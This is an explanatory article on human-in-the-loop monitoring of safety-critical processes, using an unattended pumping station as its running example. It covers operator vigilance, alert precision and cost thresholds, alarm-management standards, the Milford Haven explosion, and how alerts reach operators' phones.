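# Human-in-the-loop monitoring: combining machine alerts with operator judgement in safety-critical processes

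## What does a human operator add to a machine that watches a process?

In human-in-the-loop monitoring, a machine checks a process that mostly runs itself. It does this around the clock because a person cannot watch everything all the time. When the machine detects or predicts trouble, it sends a message to a person, who decides what to do and is supposed to handle the problems that the machine cannot. Water utilities, hospitals and vehicle fleets use versions of this arrangement.

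At an unattended pumping station, for example, sensors measure flow, pressure, vibration and motor current. About every four minutes, a model, which is a program that engineers have fitted to past records, uses the latest readings to estimate the probability that a fault is developing. If the estimate exceeds a preset threshold, the software sends an alert, which here means any machine message meant to get the operator's attention. The operator is the person who receives alerts about the process and can act on it, often through a phone app. The operator looks at the readings, may call a colleague who lives nearby, and then starts the standby pump, shuts the station down, drives out to look, or leaves it alone. Afterwards, the operator records whether there was a fault. Engineers call this record a label and can use it to test or retrain the model.

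This kind of work is called supervisory control. Automatic controllers move the valves and switch the pumps, while the operator monitors the whole process, occasionally changes settings, and steps in when something goes wrong. The National Academies' *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a review chapter written with tank crews in mind, credits Thomas Sheridan with describing the shift from active to supervisory control in 1970.

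Systems differ in how much the machine may do without approval, and the difference matters most when the operator doesn't respond. Suppose the model predicts a blockage. The software might propose starting the standby pump and wait for approval, in which case the pump stays off if the operator is asleep. Or it might start the pump itself while the operator supervises and can reverse the step. A sleeping operator would then leave the pump running, even if starting it was a mistake. An EU expert group called roughly these two arrangements human-in-the-loop and human-on-the-loop in the European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019). The match is only rough because the group's definition of human-in-the-loop, as quoted in a law firm's summary (Kramer Levin's *European Commission Issues Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*), asks for the capability to intervene in every decision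 cycle, which is weaker than a duty to approve each action. The pumping station mixes the two arrangements. Automatic controllers hold the water level without approval, and only the response to a predicted fault waits for a person.

Machine-learning researchers also use "human-in-the-loop" to describe people who supply or correct the data from which a model learns, as in *A Survey of Human-in-the-Loop for Machine Learning* (Wu, Xiao and colleagues, 2021). At the pumping station, both senses apply to the person who handles an alert, because that person's label for the alert becomes training data.

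Formal authority to intervene can have little effect in practice. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), an EU privacy authority, describes one such case in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). Between 2014 and 2019, Poland's public employment service used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three categories. Client advisors could override the result, but they had excessive workloads, too little training and no clear guidelines, and some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides. Drawing on work by Sterz and colleagues, the EDPS lists four conditions for effective oversight: a means of intervening, access to the relevant information, the agency to overrule the system, and intentions that fit the role. These conditions concern decisions about people, but they also apply to pumps. An operator whose app shows the words "fault likely" and a start button can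 intervene but has almost no information on which to base the decision. In a later checklist, the EDPS (2026) asks for more formal and fail-safe oversight where the risk is high.

### Long watches

People who monitor the readings in place of the model may miss more signals the longer they watch. Something similar happened to the Royal Air Force's airborne radar observers who searched for German submarines over the Bay of Biscay in the Second World War. They were extensively trained and had every reason to try hard, but they missed more blips as the hours passed.

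The psychologist Norman Mackworth built the Clock Test for a study requested by the RAF. People watched a pointer that moved one step every second around a blank face, and reported the rare double steps, which occurred 12 times in 20 minutes. According to the National Academies, accuracy fell by about 10 percent in the first half hour, then more slowly over the rest of a two-hour session. Later experimenters repeatedly found this decline, with at least half of the final loss typically occurring within the first 15 minutes.

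*The vigilance decrement* (2025), a review of some 75 years of this research, reproduces detection curves from three laboratories. In one, people detected about 85% of the targets at first and near 75% by the end. In the other two, detection fell from around 70% to slightly above 50%, over 80 minutes in one case and two hours in the other. Mackworth found that a telephone call, a half-hour break or feedback on performance could reduce or remove the decline. Urging people to be especially attentive had no effect.

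Psychologists still disagree about what declines during a watch. Observers might become worse at telling a target from the background, or they might demand more evidence before reporting one, perhaps because they have learned how rare targets are. In 1963, J. Mackworth and Taylor found a loss of discrimination, while Broadbent and Gregory found a stricter criterion. A third possibility is that observers stop looking at times during the watch. They would then make fewer correct reports and fewer false ones, a pattern that is hard to distinguish from a mixture of the other two effects. *The vigilance decrement* casts doubt on the first account, partly because many studies recorded very few false reports. The dispute matters little for the pumping station, because under all three accounts the operator reports fewer faults.

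How far the laboratory results apply to real monitoring is less certain. Mackworth's pointer jumped 36 times an hour, while a station with 20 faulty readings a month averages one every day and a half. People detect a smaller share of signals when signals are rarer, so the laboratory figures probably overstate how well operators would detect faults. On the other hand, Adams and colleagues gave observers complex displays with 6 to 36 signal sources and found little or no decline over several hours, although the observers missed many signals throughout. Real control rooms may be closer to these conditions.

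The chief inspector of the UK's Marine Accident Investigation Branch (MAIB) also wrote that "humans do not make good monitors" in MAIB's *Marine Accident Recommendations and Statistics* (2025), after a run of ship collisions that included the container ship Solong striking an anchored tanker. The Solong collision is a poor test of attention on long watches, though, because an interim report suggested that neither ship had a dedicated lookout, as the BBC noted in *'Radical rethink needed' over ship lookouts after North Sea crash*. The inspector added that crews can also be reluctant to switch on the functions that would alert them.

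### Bainbridge's ironies

If people watch badly, a machine should do the watching and call them when needed, but the operator still has work to do. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) describes how designers who regard the operator as unreliable automate as much as they can and leave the operator whatever they could not work out how to automate. The operator ends up with an arbitrary collection of tasks, most of them difficult, and little support for any of them.

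Monitoring is one of those tasks. Citing Mackworth, Bainbridge says it is impossible to watch a display where very little happens effectively for more than about half an hour, so automatic alarms with sound signals must do the monitoring. "Impossible" is too strong, since the curves above show people missing more targets but no collapse in performance. But somebody has to notice when the alarm system itself stops working, and an operator who has seen it work well for months will not be checking. Making the operator keep a log does not help much, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

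She also argues that an operator cannot verify a computer's decisions in real time, because designers install the computer to decide faster and take more variables into account than a person can. The operator can only judge whether the outcome looks acceptable.

Taking over is harder still, because manual skill and the ability to recall how the plant behaves both fade without use. Operators who ran plants by hand used to come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process, but an operator who has to act at once has only minimal information. Good automatic control makes this worse by hiding early signs of trouble. For example, a controller that speeds up a pump to hold the flow steady masks a slow blockage until the pump can go no faster. Bainbridge concludes that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need an operator to step in, may need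 the largest investment in training.

Bainbridge's argument is mostly reasoning from a few studies and from observation of process plants and flight decks, and she doesn't measure how often these failures happen. It has still held up well. *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30*, which revisits the argument through case studies in three domains, finds that technology has become faster and more reliable but the ironies remain.

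Her point about checking decisions has a partial answer for predictive models. Redoing the model's arithmetic would indeed be pointless, but the operator can bring in evidence that the model never received.

### What the model lacks

A model uses only the readings it receives. If a contractor is flushing the pipe, or a technician has mounted a new pressure sensor badly, the readings may look just like a fault. An operator who has heard about the work can clear the alert in seconds. An operator may also hear of a possible fault while every sensor reads normal, for example when a passer-by reports a smell or a noise.

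Marine Link's *Time to Rethink Watchkeeping* (2026) reports on a Finnish research project that interviewed seafarers about what a human lookout contributes. Kalevi Tervo of the engineering company ABB, who took part in the project, says that lookouts perform undocumented tasks, use initiative and decide for themselves when extra information is worth passing on. An automated system works only within its operational envelope, the range of conditions its designers provided for. Tervo thinks an electronic lookout is most useful on open seas in good weather, when little changes and people get bored. This evidence is testimony rather than measurement, but ABB develops electronic lookouts, so it has no obvious motive to exaggerate what people contribute.

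*The ironies of human factors*, a 2025 reply to Bainbridge, argues more broadly that human factors as a discipline tends to treat variation in how people work as a liability, even though few of its own solutions would work without that variation.

Models also fail on conditions absent from their data. In 2016 a Tesla in Autopilot mode failed to detect a white truck crossing the highway against a bright sky, and the crash was fatal. The EDPS attributes this to lighting and obstacles that were underrepresented in the training data. It also warns against assuming that a system will hand over to a person in such cases. Even a system that computes a high uncertainty will not hand over unless someone has built a mechanism for it. Similarly, if the pumping station's model catches 90% of faults in testing, that rate applies to faults like those in the test records. The rate could be far lower for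 a type of failure the station has never had, and the operator would get no alert for the faults the model missed.

A person and a model together do not necessarily do better than either alone. The EDPS lists the assumption that they do as a common mistake, because a slow operator can delay a fast algorithm, and even a competent one can make errors when the algorithm is opaque and misleading.

### Why an accurate model is usually wrong when it alerts

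Each check of the station has one of four outcomes. During a developing fault, an alert is a hit and silence is a miss. When there is no fault, an alert is a false alarm (also called a false alert) and silence is a correct silence.

Four measures follow from counting these outcomes:

- Sensitivity is the share of real faults that the model detects: hits divided by hits plus misses.
- The false-positive rate is the share of fault-free intervals that the model wrongly flags: false alarms divided by false alarms plus correct silences.
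- The base rate is how often the fault occurs among all the intervals checked.
- Precision is the share of alerts that point to a real fault: hits divided by all alerts. Medical writers call it positive predictive value.

In an invented but plausible example, the software checks the station 10,000 times a month, and 20 of those checks fall during a developing fault, a base rate of 0.2%. The model has a sensitivity of 90% and a false-positive rate of 2%, so it flags 18 of the 20 faulty intervals and about 200 of the 9,980 fault-free ones.

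| | Fault developing | No fault | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 18 hits | about 200 false alarms | about 218 |
| Silence | 2 misses | about 9,780 correct silences | about 9,782 |
| Total | 20 | 9,980 | 10,000 |

Of about 218 alerts, 18 are right, so precision is about 8%. Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the same answer without the counting:

$$P(\text{fault} \mid \text{alert}) = \frac{0.90 \times 0.002}{0.90 \times 0.002 + 0.02 \times 0.998} \approx 0.083$$

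The odds form of the rule makes the reason easier to see. Before any alert, the odds of a fault are 20 to 9,980, or 1 to 499. An alert is 45 times as probable when there is a fault as when there is none (90% divided by 2%, the likelihood ratio). Multiplying the initial odds by this ratio gives 45 to 499, or about 1 to 11. Although the alert is strong evidence, a fault remains unlikely because the initial odds against it were almost 500 to 1.

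The 90% and 2% are shares of different groups, one 499 times larger than the other, and people tend to go wrong by treating them as shares of the same group. Overall accuracy, the share of all checks that the model gets right, is even less informative. This model's accuracy is 98%, but a system that never alerted would reach 99.8%.

Better sensitivity would barely improve precision, which would be only 9% even if the model caught all 20 faulty intervals. Cutting the false-positive rate from 2% to 0.2% would raise precision to about 47%. Moving the original model to a station with ten times as many faulty intervals would have about the same effect, because it would produce 180 hits and 196 false alarms there. Precision therefore depends on the site as well as the model, so a vendor's figure from a fault-prone test site is a poor guide to precision at a site where faults are rare.

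The 20 faulty checks are intervals, so several of them can come from the same fault. A single blockage that develops over an hour and a half would fill all 20, and the 18 hits would then all be messages about one pump.

Even at 8% precision, the model is very useful. An alert raises the probability of a fault from 1 in 500 to about 1 in 12, and the absence of an alert lowers it to about 1 in 4,900. An operator has to check 218 sets of readings a month instead of 10,000, which is a manageable seven or so a day. The model cannot distinguish the 18 true alerts from the 200 false ones using the readings it has. The operator might be able to, with a camera image, a phone call or knowledge of that morning's maintenance work, unless they have started ignoring alerts because there are eleven false ones for every true one.

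## When should the machine raise an alert?

The acceptable number of false alerts depends on how the effort of a needless check compares with the harm from a missed fault. If a check takes the operator 20 minutes and a missed blockage floods a street with sewage, even eleven false alerts for every true one are acceptable.

### The cost rule

Let $p$ be the probability that a fault is developing and $C_F$ the cost of a needless check. Let $C_M$ be the cost of missing a fault, beyond what the same fault would have cost if the operator had caught it. An alert wastes a check with probability $1-p$, so its expected cost is $(1-p)C_F$. The expected cost of silence is $pC_M$. Alerting is therefore the cheaper choice when

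$$p\,C_M > (1-p)\,C_F, \quad\text{that is, when}\quad p > \frac{C_F}{C_F + C_M}$$

If a missed fault costs 100 times as much as a needless check, the threshold is 1/101, or about 1%. This rule applies the general principle, set out in Elkan's *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (2001), of choosing the option with the lowest expected cost. A threshold of 50%, a common software default, is right only if both errors cost the same. If a miss costs less than a needless check, the threshold rises above 50%. *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?* (2026), a paper on allocating donated kidneys, counts a miss as half as costly as a false positive in its main results, which puts the threshold at two thirds.

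The pumping station's alerts are worth sending as a group if a miss does more harm than about 11 needless checks. That figure is an average over all the alerts, whereas the threshold applies to the weakest one. With a threshold of 1%, precision can be 8% because many alerts come from predictions well above 1%.

$C_M$ is harder to estimate than $C_F$ because it includes only losses that an alert would have prevented, and operators don't always respond correctly. *Control systems*, from the UK's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), gives a typical failure rate of one demand in ten for a well-designed system, and one in a hundred at best. If one response in ten fails, the threshold rises only from 1% to 1.1%. Repeated checking matters more. Missing a blockage at 10:00 does little harm if the model will flag it at 10:04, so engineers should assign the cost of a miss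 to a whole fault rather than to each four-minute interval.

Sensor data don't show how harmful a miss or a needless check would be. *Three myths about risk thresholds for prediction models* argues that in medicine, nobody can calculate the best threshold from predictions and outcomes alone, because it depends on the harm of a false positive and the benefit of a true one. Engineers who have inherited a threshold can still work out the relative harms it implies. For instance, a threshold of 5% makes sense only if a miss is 19 times as bad as a needless check.

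### Why the scores must be calibrated

The rule compares a predicted risk with a cost ratio, so the percentages have to be right. If a model is calibrated, a fault is developing in about 5% of the intervals to which it assigns a 5% risk, and likewise for other percentages. Many models rank intervals in roughly the right order but get the percentages wrong. Suppose the station's model reports 0.3% whenever the true risk is 3%. With a threshold of 1%, the software would raise no alert for these intervals, even though their risk is three times the threshold.

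*Decision from Suboptimal Classifiers* (2025) proves that correcting a model's scores to calibrated probabilities and then applying the cost threshold gives the best decisions obtainable from those scores. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) points out that engineers with a calibrated model also know how to move the threshold if the base rate or the costs shift. For a single fixed threshold, full calibration is unnecessary because engineers only have to find the score at which the true risk equals the threshold, and every interval that scores above it gets an alert.

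*Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) measured the effect of poor calibration in text classifiers that either acted automatically or passed an item to a reviewer. A wrong action counted as much as ten reviews. For one well-calibrated classifier, the cost rule's threshold gave an average loss equivalent to 0.248 reviews per item, close to the 0.234 from a threshold fitted to the data. For a poorly calibrated one, the loss was 0.99, about the same as reviewing everything. Rescaling its scores reduced the loss to 0.79.

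The results were less clear when a wrong action was counted as being as bad as 100 reviews. A fitted threshold then depended on only a few errors, and for one classifier it did worse on new data than the cost rule (0.90 against 0.59). Rescaling the scores made another classifier worse, because a single adjustment to all the scores may not suit the extreme ones.

The pumping station has the same difficulty. Among 1,000 intervals with a true risk of 1%, about ten would be faulty, give or take three. At a station with 20 faulty intervals a month, possibly all from one blockage, engineers would need a long time to check whether intervals given a 1% risk are faulty 1% of the time. They would probably have to pool records from many stations, even though their base rates differ.

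### Limited attention

The cost rule considers each alert separately and doesn't account for the operator's other work. One station sends about 7 alerts a day, which take about 2.4 hours if each needs 20 minutes. Ten such stations would give one person about 24 hours of work a day.

Utilisation is the share of the available time that alerts take up, or the number of alerts per hour multiplied by the hours each one takes. Delays become serious well before it reaches 100%, because alerts arrive irregularly. In the simplest queueing model, alerts arrive at random and one operator handles them in order, with handling times that vary widely around an average $S$. If $\rho$ is the utilisation, the average wait before the operator starts on an alert is

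$$W = \frac{\rho}{1-\rho}\,S$$

For the example, with somebody at the desk day and night, this gives:

| Stations | Utilisation | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 2 minutes |
| 5 | 50% | 20 minutes |
| 8 | 81% | about 1.4 hours |
| 9 | 91% | about 3.3 hours |
| 10 | 101% | grows without limit |

A blockage that develops over an hour and a half would often be complete before an operator with nine stations looked at the first alert. Real waits could be even longer, since a storm can disturb every station at once. However, an operator can take urgent alerts first, which the formula does not account for.

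Researchers who study how many robots one person can control use a related estimate called fan-out. They divide the time a machine can run unattended by the time each intervention takes, then add one for the machine that has the person's attention. A station that needs 20 minutes of attention every 198 minutes runs alone for 178 of them, so the fan-out is 178/20 + 1, or about ten. At that number the operator's utilisation reaches 100%, so it is an upper limit, and it assumes that no two stations need attention at once. In this example, five stations would be more sensible.

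One way to repair the cost rule is to include the harm, $w$, that an alert does by delaying other alerts. The delay occurs whether the alert is right or wrong, so the threshold becomes $(C_F + w)/(C_F + C_M)$. With $C_F = 1$, $C_M = 100$ and $w = 4$, it rises from about 1% to about 5%. Engineers will rarely know $w$, but they can set a limit of, say, 20 alerts a day and raise the threshold until the expected number falls within it. If some faults cost much more than others, the software should rank possible alerts by risk multiplied by cost.

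An alert budget means withholding some alerts that would be worth checking if operators had time. If there are many, the utility should hire another operator or get a better model. Cutting the false-positive rate from 2% to 0.2% would leave ten stations with about 13 alerts a day, or roughly four hours of work.

### What control-room standards ask for

Chemical plants and refineries had too many alerts long before they had predictive models. Digital control systems let engineers add an alarm with a few clicks, and they added many. Human Factors 101's *Alarm management* quotes an account of an Esso site where investigators counted 8,500 alarms in one 12-hour shift, about 12 a minute.

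Three documents guide the industry's response. The International Society of Automation (ISA) publishes ISA-18.2, *Management of Alarm Systems for the Process Industries* (2016). The international counterpart is IEC 62682, whose second edition the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) released in December 2022. The third is EEMUA 191, *Alarm Systems* (2024), the fourth edition of a guide from a British-based association of equipment users. US regulators and accident investigators use ISA-18.2 as a yardstick, according to ISA's *From managing to optimizing alarms*.

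An alarm tells the operator about a malfunction, deviation or abnormal condition "requiring a timely response", according to the standard's definition as repeated in ISA's *Alarm Monitoring, Assessment, and Audit* (2022). A message that needs no response is therefore not an alarm. HSE's *Why is alarm management an issue?* adds that every alarm should have a defined response and leave enough time to carry it out. Plants apply these tests through rationalisation, in which a team reviews the alarms and records each alarm's consequence, operator action and priority.

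An alert that is right 8% of the time can pass these tests, because HSE accepts conditions that require timely assessment or action. But an alert that reads "fault likely" without stating what the operator should check would fail.

IChemE Safety Centre's *Lead Process Safety Metrics Alarm Rationalisation* (2021), guidance from a chemical engineers' body, collects targets from the ISA and IEC standards of the time and the third edition of EEMUA 191:

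| Measure, per operator console | Target | Poor |
|---|---|---|
| Average alarms in ten minutes | about 1 | more than 2 |
| Most alarms in any ten minutes | 10 or fewer | more than 20 |
| Share of time in an alarm flood | under 1% | over 2.5% |
| Alarms active for a day or so | fewer than 5 | more than 20 |

An alarm flood is a period when alarms arrive faster than the operator can manage. In the IChemE guidance, a flood typically starts when more than ten alarms occur in ten minutes and ends when the rate drops below five in ten minutes.

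These targets are based mostly on experience rather than measurement. The trade magazine Chemical Engineering says they rest largely on what the companies on the committees had found workable. The agreement between the documents is also weaker evidence than it looks, because ISA committee leaders ran the work on the first edition of IEC 62682, and ISA then based its own 2016 revision on that edition.

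The main target also looks too high given the queueing arithmetic. The IChemE Safety Centre expects an operator to need ten minutes on average to assess an alarm, act and see the process recover, so one alarm every ten minutes would mean a utilisation of 100%. Presumably many alarms take less time, but for slower work the target is clearly too high. The operator with ten pumping stations has no time left at 73 alerts a day, about half of the 144 that the target allows. According to the guidance, however, its benchmarks apply to centralised control rooms, and other industries should adjust them.

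Operators use priorities to decide which alarm to take first. NIH's *Alarm Management* (2022) describes the usual method, which combines the severity of the consequences with the time available to respond. About 80% of alarms should have low priority, 15% medium and 5% high. In a student dissertation on two companies, Hills found that high-priority alarms averaged five to six times the recommended share. This is understandable, since each engineer wants the operator to notice their alarm, but overuse makes the label useless. The usual method also leaves out likelihood, which was reasonable for an alarm that reports a measured pressure, but a predictive alert's priority needs to include it.

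### Milford Haven

On Sunday 24 July 1994, a severe electrical storm disturbed several units at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales. Lightning started a fire that stopped the crude distillation unit. During the morning, all the Pembroke Cracking Company units that it fed shut down except the catalytic cracking unit, which breaks heavy oil into lighter products.

The explosion came about five hours later. HSE's *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven*, the regulator's summary of its investigation, traces it to a process vessel's outlet valve that was shut while the control system showed it as open. Pumps kept sending liquid into the vessel, and once it was full, the liquid could escape only through the pressure relief system into the flare line, which could not handle it. A pipe failed and released about 20 tonnes of hydrocarbons, which ignited some 110 metres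 from the flare drum. The accident injured 26 people.

HSE concluded that the excessive number of alarms throughout those five hours made the operators' response less effective. It also criticised control panel graphics that gave no overview of the process, a plant modification whose consequences nobody had assessed, and attempts to keep the unit running when it should have been shut down. It is hard to say how much the alarms contributed. With fewer alarms, operators would still have seen a valve marked open, but they might have had time to ask why liquid was going into the vessel and not coming out.

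Most of those alarms were probably true, in the sense that a temperature, level or pressure had crossed its limit. If so, better precision would not have prevented the flood. A model that sends a correct alert for each consequence of a single fault can overwhelm an operator, just as a model that sends many false alerts can.

### Getting by with fewer alerts

The simplest remedy is a time delay. Suppose the station's software alerts only when the model flags two checks in a row. The first flag raises the odds of a fault from 1:499 to 45:499, a probability of about 8%. If the second flag were independent evidence, it would multiply the odds by 45 again, to about 4:1, a probability of about 80%. The wait for the second flag would be about four minutes.

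In practice, successive readings aren't independent. A badly mounted sensor is just as wrong at 10:04 as at 10:00, so the second flag adds no information. The true figure lies between 8% and 80%, and engineers can estimate it from past records. Waiting for a second flag misses few slow faults, since a blockage that spans 20 checks gives the model many chances to flag two checks in a row, but it is a poor choice for a burst pipe.

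A deadband prevents repeated alerts when a prediction hovers around the threshold. For example, the software might raise an alert when the risk reaches 1% and clear it only when the risk falls below 0.5%. ISA treats delays and deadbands as part of basic alarm design. Plants can also repair or remove the few alarms that repeat most often, which the IChemE Safety Centre recommends as a way to greatly reduce alarms with little effort.

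Grouping combines messages with the same cause. The 18 hits from one blockage could be a single alert that the software updates as the evidence grows. A second fault at the same station could go unnoticed in the group, so a new kind of reading should open a new alert.

Suppression by plant state removes alarms for conditions that are normal for what the plant is doing. For example, low flow signals a problem when a pump is running but is expected when an operator has just stopped it. According to the consultancy exida, the US Chemical Safety Board listed the lack of state-based alarming as a contributing factor in a 2018 gas-well blowout in Oklahoma that killed five workers.

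Listing which alarms to expect in each state normally takes a lot of manual work. In *Develop and Document a State-Based Alarm System for a Nuclear Power Plant*, Langstrand, McDonald and Nguyen (2020) recorded 20 runs of a reactor simulator and trained a model to predict, from ten seconds of readings, which alarms belong to normal behaviour. The control room would highlight only the unexpected ones. In a test with a coolant leak that led to an emergency shutdown, the model classified 36 of the 105 alarms as unexpected. Only 7 of the first 50 alarms were unexpected, and those 7 pointed to the cause.

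During a normal cooldown, the model marked six of nine new alarms as unexpected, although all nine were expected. Such errors only add clutter, but hiding a real warning could be disastrous, and a few simulator runs cannot show how often the model would do so. The researchers expected the shorter list to help a crew diagnose problems, but these runs measured only the model's sorting, not a crew's performance.

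*A Data-driven Approach to Improve Control Room Operators' Response* (Tamascelli, Scarponi and colleagues, 2021) used records from an ammonia plant, most of them from around a power outage, when alarms often exceeded 1,000 a day. The model predicted which alarms would return within 30 minutes of an operator acknowledging them, so that the operator could concentrate on those. With the default threshold of 50%, it caught 2 of 41 such cases, and half of its warnings were right. With the threshold lowered to 1.2%, it caught 90% of them, and 34% of its warnings were right.

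The researchers justified the change by noting that sensitivity rose five times as much as precision fell, but the two percentages aren't directly comparable because sensitivity is a share of recurring alarms and precision is a share of warnings. Counting cases is clearer. The lower threshold found about 35 more recurring alarms but gave about 71 more false warnings, which is worthwhile if missing a recurring alarm is worse than making two needless checks. The researchers chose the threshold using the same data they used to measure its performance, so it would probably do somewhat worse on new alarms.

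Graded alerts use several thresholds instead of one, and the cost rule can be used to set each one. If checking the readings costs 1, driving to the station costs 20 and missing a fault costs 100, the thresholds are about 1% for checking and 17% for driving. The software could list weaker predictions for the operator's next routine check and phone the operator about stronger ones. This reduces interruptions, provided operators don't learn to ignore the lower-level alerts.

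### Early warning against precision

An early alert gives the operator more time but rests on weaker evidence. In the first few minutes of a blockage, the motor current may have risen only as much as it does on an ordinary wet day. An hour later the pattern may be unmistakable, but by then the operator may only be able to repair the pump.

The latest useful time for an alert depends on how long the operator needs to respond. If the blockage takes 90 minutes to stop the pump, and the operator needs 10 minutes to notice and assess the alert and 40 to reach the station, the alert has to arrive within the first 40 minutes. The software can make about ten checks in that time to gather evidence, but it should stop waiting when another reading is worth less than the minutes it takes. Tamascelli and colleagues similarly based their 30-minute window on guidance about how long an operator needs to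 act.

If the operator can start the standby pump from the phone, the alert no longer has to allow time for the 40-minute drive, so the software can wait longer for better evidence. Even a weak early prediction can be useful when responding to it takes little effort, such as asking a colleague who is already nearby to stay in the area.

Precision also depends on how soon a fault must follow an alert for engineers to count the alert as correct. They will count more of the same alerts as correct if they allow a day rather than an hour, so a vendor can improve its reported precision by lengthening this window. The operator needs to know what share of alerts come early enough before a fault to leave time to act, but late enough that a check would find something.

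## How does an alert reach the right person's phone?

An alert sent on time may still not reach anyone who will act on it. The operator's phone may be muted or out of range, or two colleagues may have swapped shifts without telling anyone. Hospitals have the same problem when a nurse is too far from a patient's monitor to hear it. The medical alarm standard IEC 60601-1-8 has precise terms for the steps between a machine and the person who responds. Its second amendment introduced most of these terms (IEC, 2020).

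### From source to operator

IEC requires every alarm system to have three functions. The source detects a condition that needs attention, and the integrator directs it to the right recipient. The communicator, such as a pager or phone, produces the sound or message that the operator notices. One device may perform several of these functions.

Suppose that at 02:00 the pumping station's model predicts that a blockage will stop a pump in about an hour. The monitoring software, which is the source, sends an alert to the integrator, a server at the water utility. The server looks up who is on duty and sends the alert to the communicator, which is operator A's phone. It then waits for A to answer or for the monitoring software to report that the condition has ended.

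The standard provides for three response states:

- *Responsibility accepted* means that A has taken ownership of the alert.
- *Responsibility rejected* means that A has declined it, perhaps because she is already driving to another station.
- *Responsibility undefined* means that neither answer arrived within a set period. The system enters this state automatically.

If operator A rejects the alert or doesn't answer, the server can redirect it to operator B. It can also raise the alert's priority or give it a more urgent sound. The IEC uses "escalation" only for raising priority or urgency, though in everyday use the word also covers redirection.

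IEC's *Application of risk management for IT-networks incorporating medical devices* (2014), a guidance report, gives the example of a pulse oximeter, which measures the oxygen in a patient's blood. When the oxygen level falls, the integrator alerts one clinician, who rejects responsibility. The integrator then redirects the alert to a colleague, who accepts. The acceptance goes back to the oximeter, which pauses its sound. The alarm ends once the colleague has adjusted the patient's oxygen supply.

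The app needs separate buttons for "I can't take this" and "there is no fault". If A thinks the 02:00 alert is false and presses "reject", which only declines responsibility, the server will wake B unnecessarily. A should instead accept the alert, check the readings and close it.

Operators must also be able to withdraw an acceptance while the condition lasts, as A will need to do if her car breaks down on the way. Under the 2014 guidance, the system should also escalate a condition that stays uncorrected for long and notify more operators.

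### Three kinds of system

A *distributed information system* sends information about alarms but doesn't guarantee delivery, so IEC intends it for people who already know about an alarm from another system and want the details. If a remote device in such a system can't raise an alarm when its connection breaks, it must carry a warning not to rely on it for receiving alarms. IEC gives one-way paging as an example.

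In a *distributed alarm system*, each component confirms or guarantees that the message has reached the next one, and if a connection fails, the system raises a separate technical alarm. This technical confirmation shows that the alert reached the recipient's phone, but the recipient may have left the phone in another room.

A *distributed alarm system with operator confirmation* also receives the operator's answer. The pumping station needs this kind because whether the server should try B depends on what A has done.

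IEC does not use "responsibility undefined" for a broken connection. Keeping the two cases separate saves time because the server can alert B immediately if A's phone is unreachable, instead of waiting five minutes for A to answer a message she never received.

Manufacturers must also state how long a message can take to arrive. The *Guideline for Patient Monitoring and Medical Alarm Systems in hospitals* (2025), from NVKF, a Dutch association of clinical physicists, gives 10 seconds as the ideal maximum time for an alarm to reach a mobile device. A one-minute delay could be acceptable at a pumping station, provided the utility knows to expect it.

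### What a push notification guarantees

Ordinary push notifications, like those from a news app, are among the systems that only inform. The utility controls only the first step, in which its server sends the message to Apple's or Google's push service. That service forwards the message to the phone, and the phone's settings determine whether it lights up or makes a sound.

Apple's *Sending notification requests to APNs* describes the company's push service as "best-effort". The service may reorder or throttle notifications, and sometimes it doesn't deliver them. While a phone is offline, the service stores only one notification per app, usually the latest. If three stations send alerts while A is driving through a valley without a signal, she may see only one of them afterwards. The app should therefore fetch the full list of open alerts from the utility's server whenever it connects. The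 utility can set an expiry time for each notification, but Apple warns that a notification may still arrive after that time.

Google's Firebase service sends messages to Android phones at normal priority by default. Firebase's *Set and manage Android message priority* explains that a normal-priority message may have to wait while the phone is in a battery-saving mode, whereas a high-priority message can wake the phone. However, Firebase may downgrade an app's high-priority messages if they haven't produced visible notifications in the past seven days. This also happens if the operator has switched off notifications for the app.

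Delivery doesn't guarantee a sound either. iPhones have a mute switch and a setting called Focus, which holds back notifications while the owner is asleep or working, for example. Apple distinguishes four levels of notification in its design guidelines:

| Level | Breaks through Focus | Makes a sound on a muted iPhone |
|---|---|---|
| Passive | No | No |
| Active | No | No |
| Time sensitive | Yes, unless the user has turned this off | No |
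| Critical | Yes | Yes |

If an operator has muted her iPhone and gone to bed, only a critical notification will make a sound. Apple's *UNNotificationInterruptionLevel.critical* states that developers need Apple's approval to send one. According to Apple's design guidelines, these notifications typically come from public agencies or from apps that help people manage their health or home. A water utility may well get approval, but it should find out before it builds a night rota around the app. If Apple refuses, the utility could give the operator on duty a separate phone that stays unmuted.

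Companies that send notifications on behalf of others add one more place where an alert can get lost. OneSignal, one such company, once reported that about 3% of Apple notifications were failing after a slight change in how Apple's connections work. At a station that sends seven alerts a day, probably nobody would notice a 3% loss.

Aggregated delivery statistics can reveal a general problem, but they don't show whether A received the 02:00 alert. 9to5Mac (2023) reported that Apple had begun to give developers these statistics, with explanations of why its service discards notifications. Firebase says that some of its delivery metrics leave out certain notifications, which can lower the count by up to 15%.

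The utility can confirm delivery itself by having the app send the server a receipt as soon as an alert arrives. If no receipt comes within a minute, the server tries a text message or an automated call and also alerts B. Sometimes the alert arrives but the receipt doesn't, so repeated alerts should carry the same identifier, which Apple's service can use to merge them into one notification.

Receipts reveal a dead phone only after an alert has been sent. A design by Kasparick, Golatowski and Timmermann, in *A Safe and Interoperable Distributed Alarm Notification System for PoC Medical Devices*, detects the problem earlier. A remote device, such as a phone, has to keep confirming to the bedside monitor that it is ready to sound an alarm. If a confirmation doesn't arrive in time, the monitor goes back to sounding its own alarms. The researchers built a demonstrator, which shows that the mechanism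 can work but not how often it would fail on a ward.

If the utility's server copied this on Android by checking A's phone every few minutes with invisible high-priority messages, Firebase might downgrade the app's messages, including the real alerts. Normal-priority checks avoid this problem, but a sleeping phone may answer them late. A visible test alert at the start of each shift is simpler and also shows whether the operator can hear it.

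### A trial of sepsis alerts

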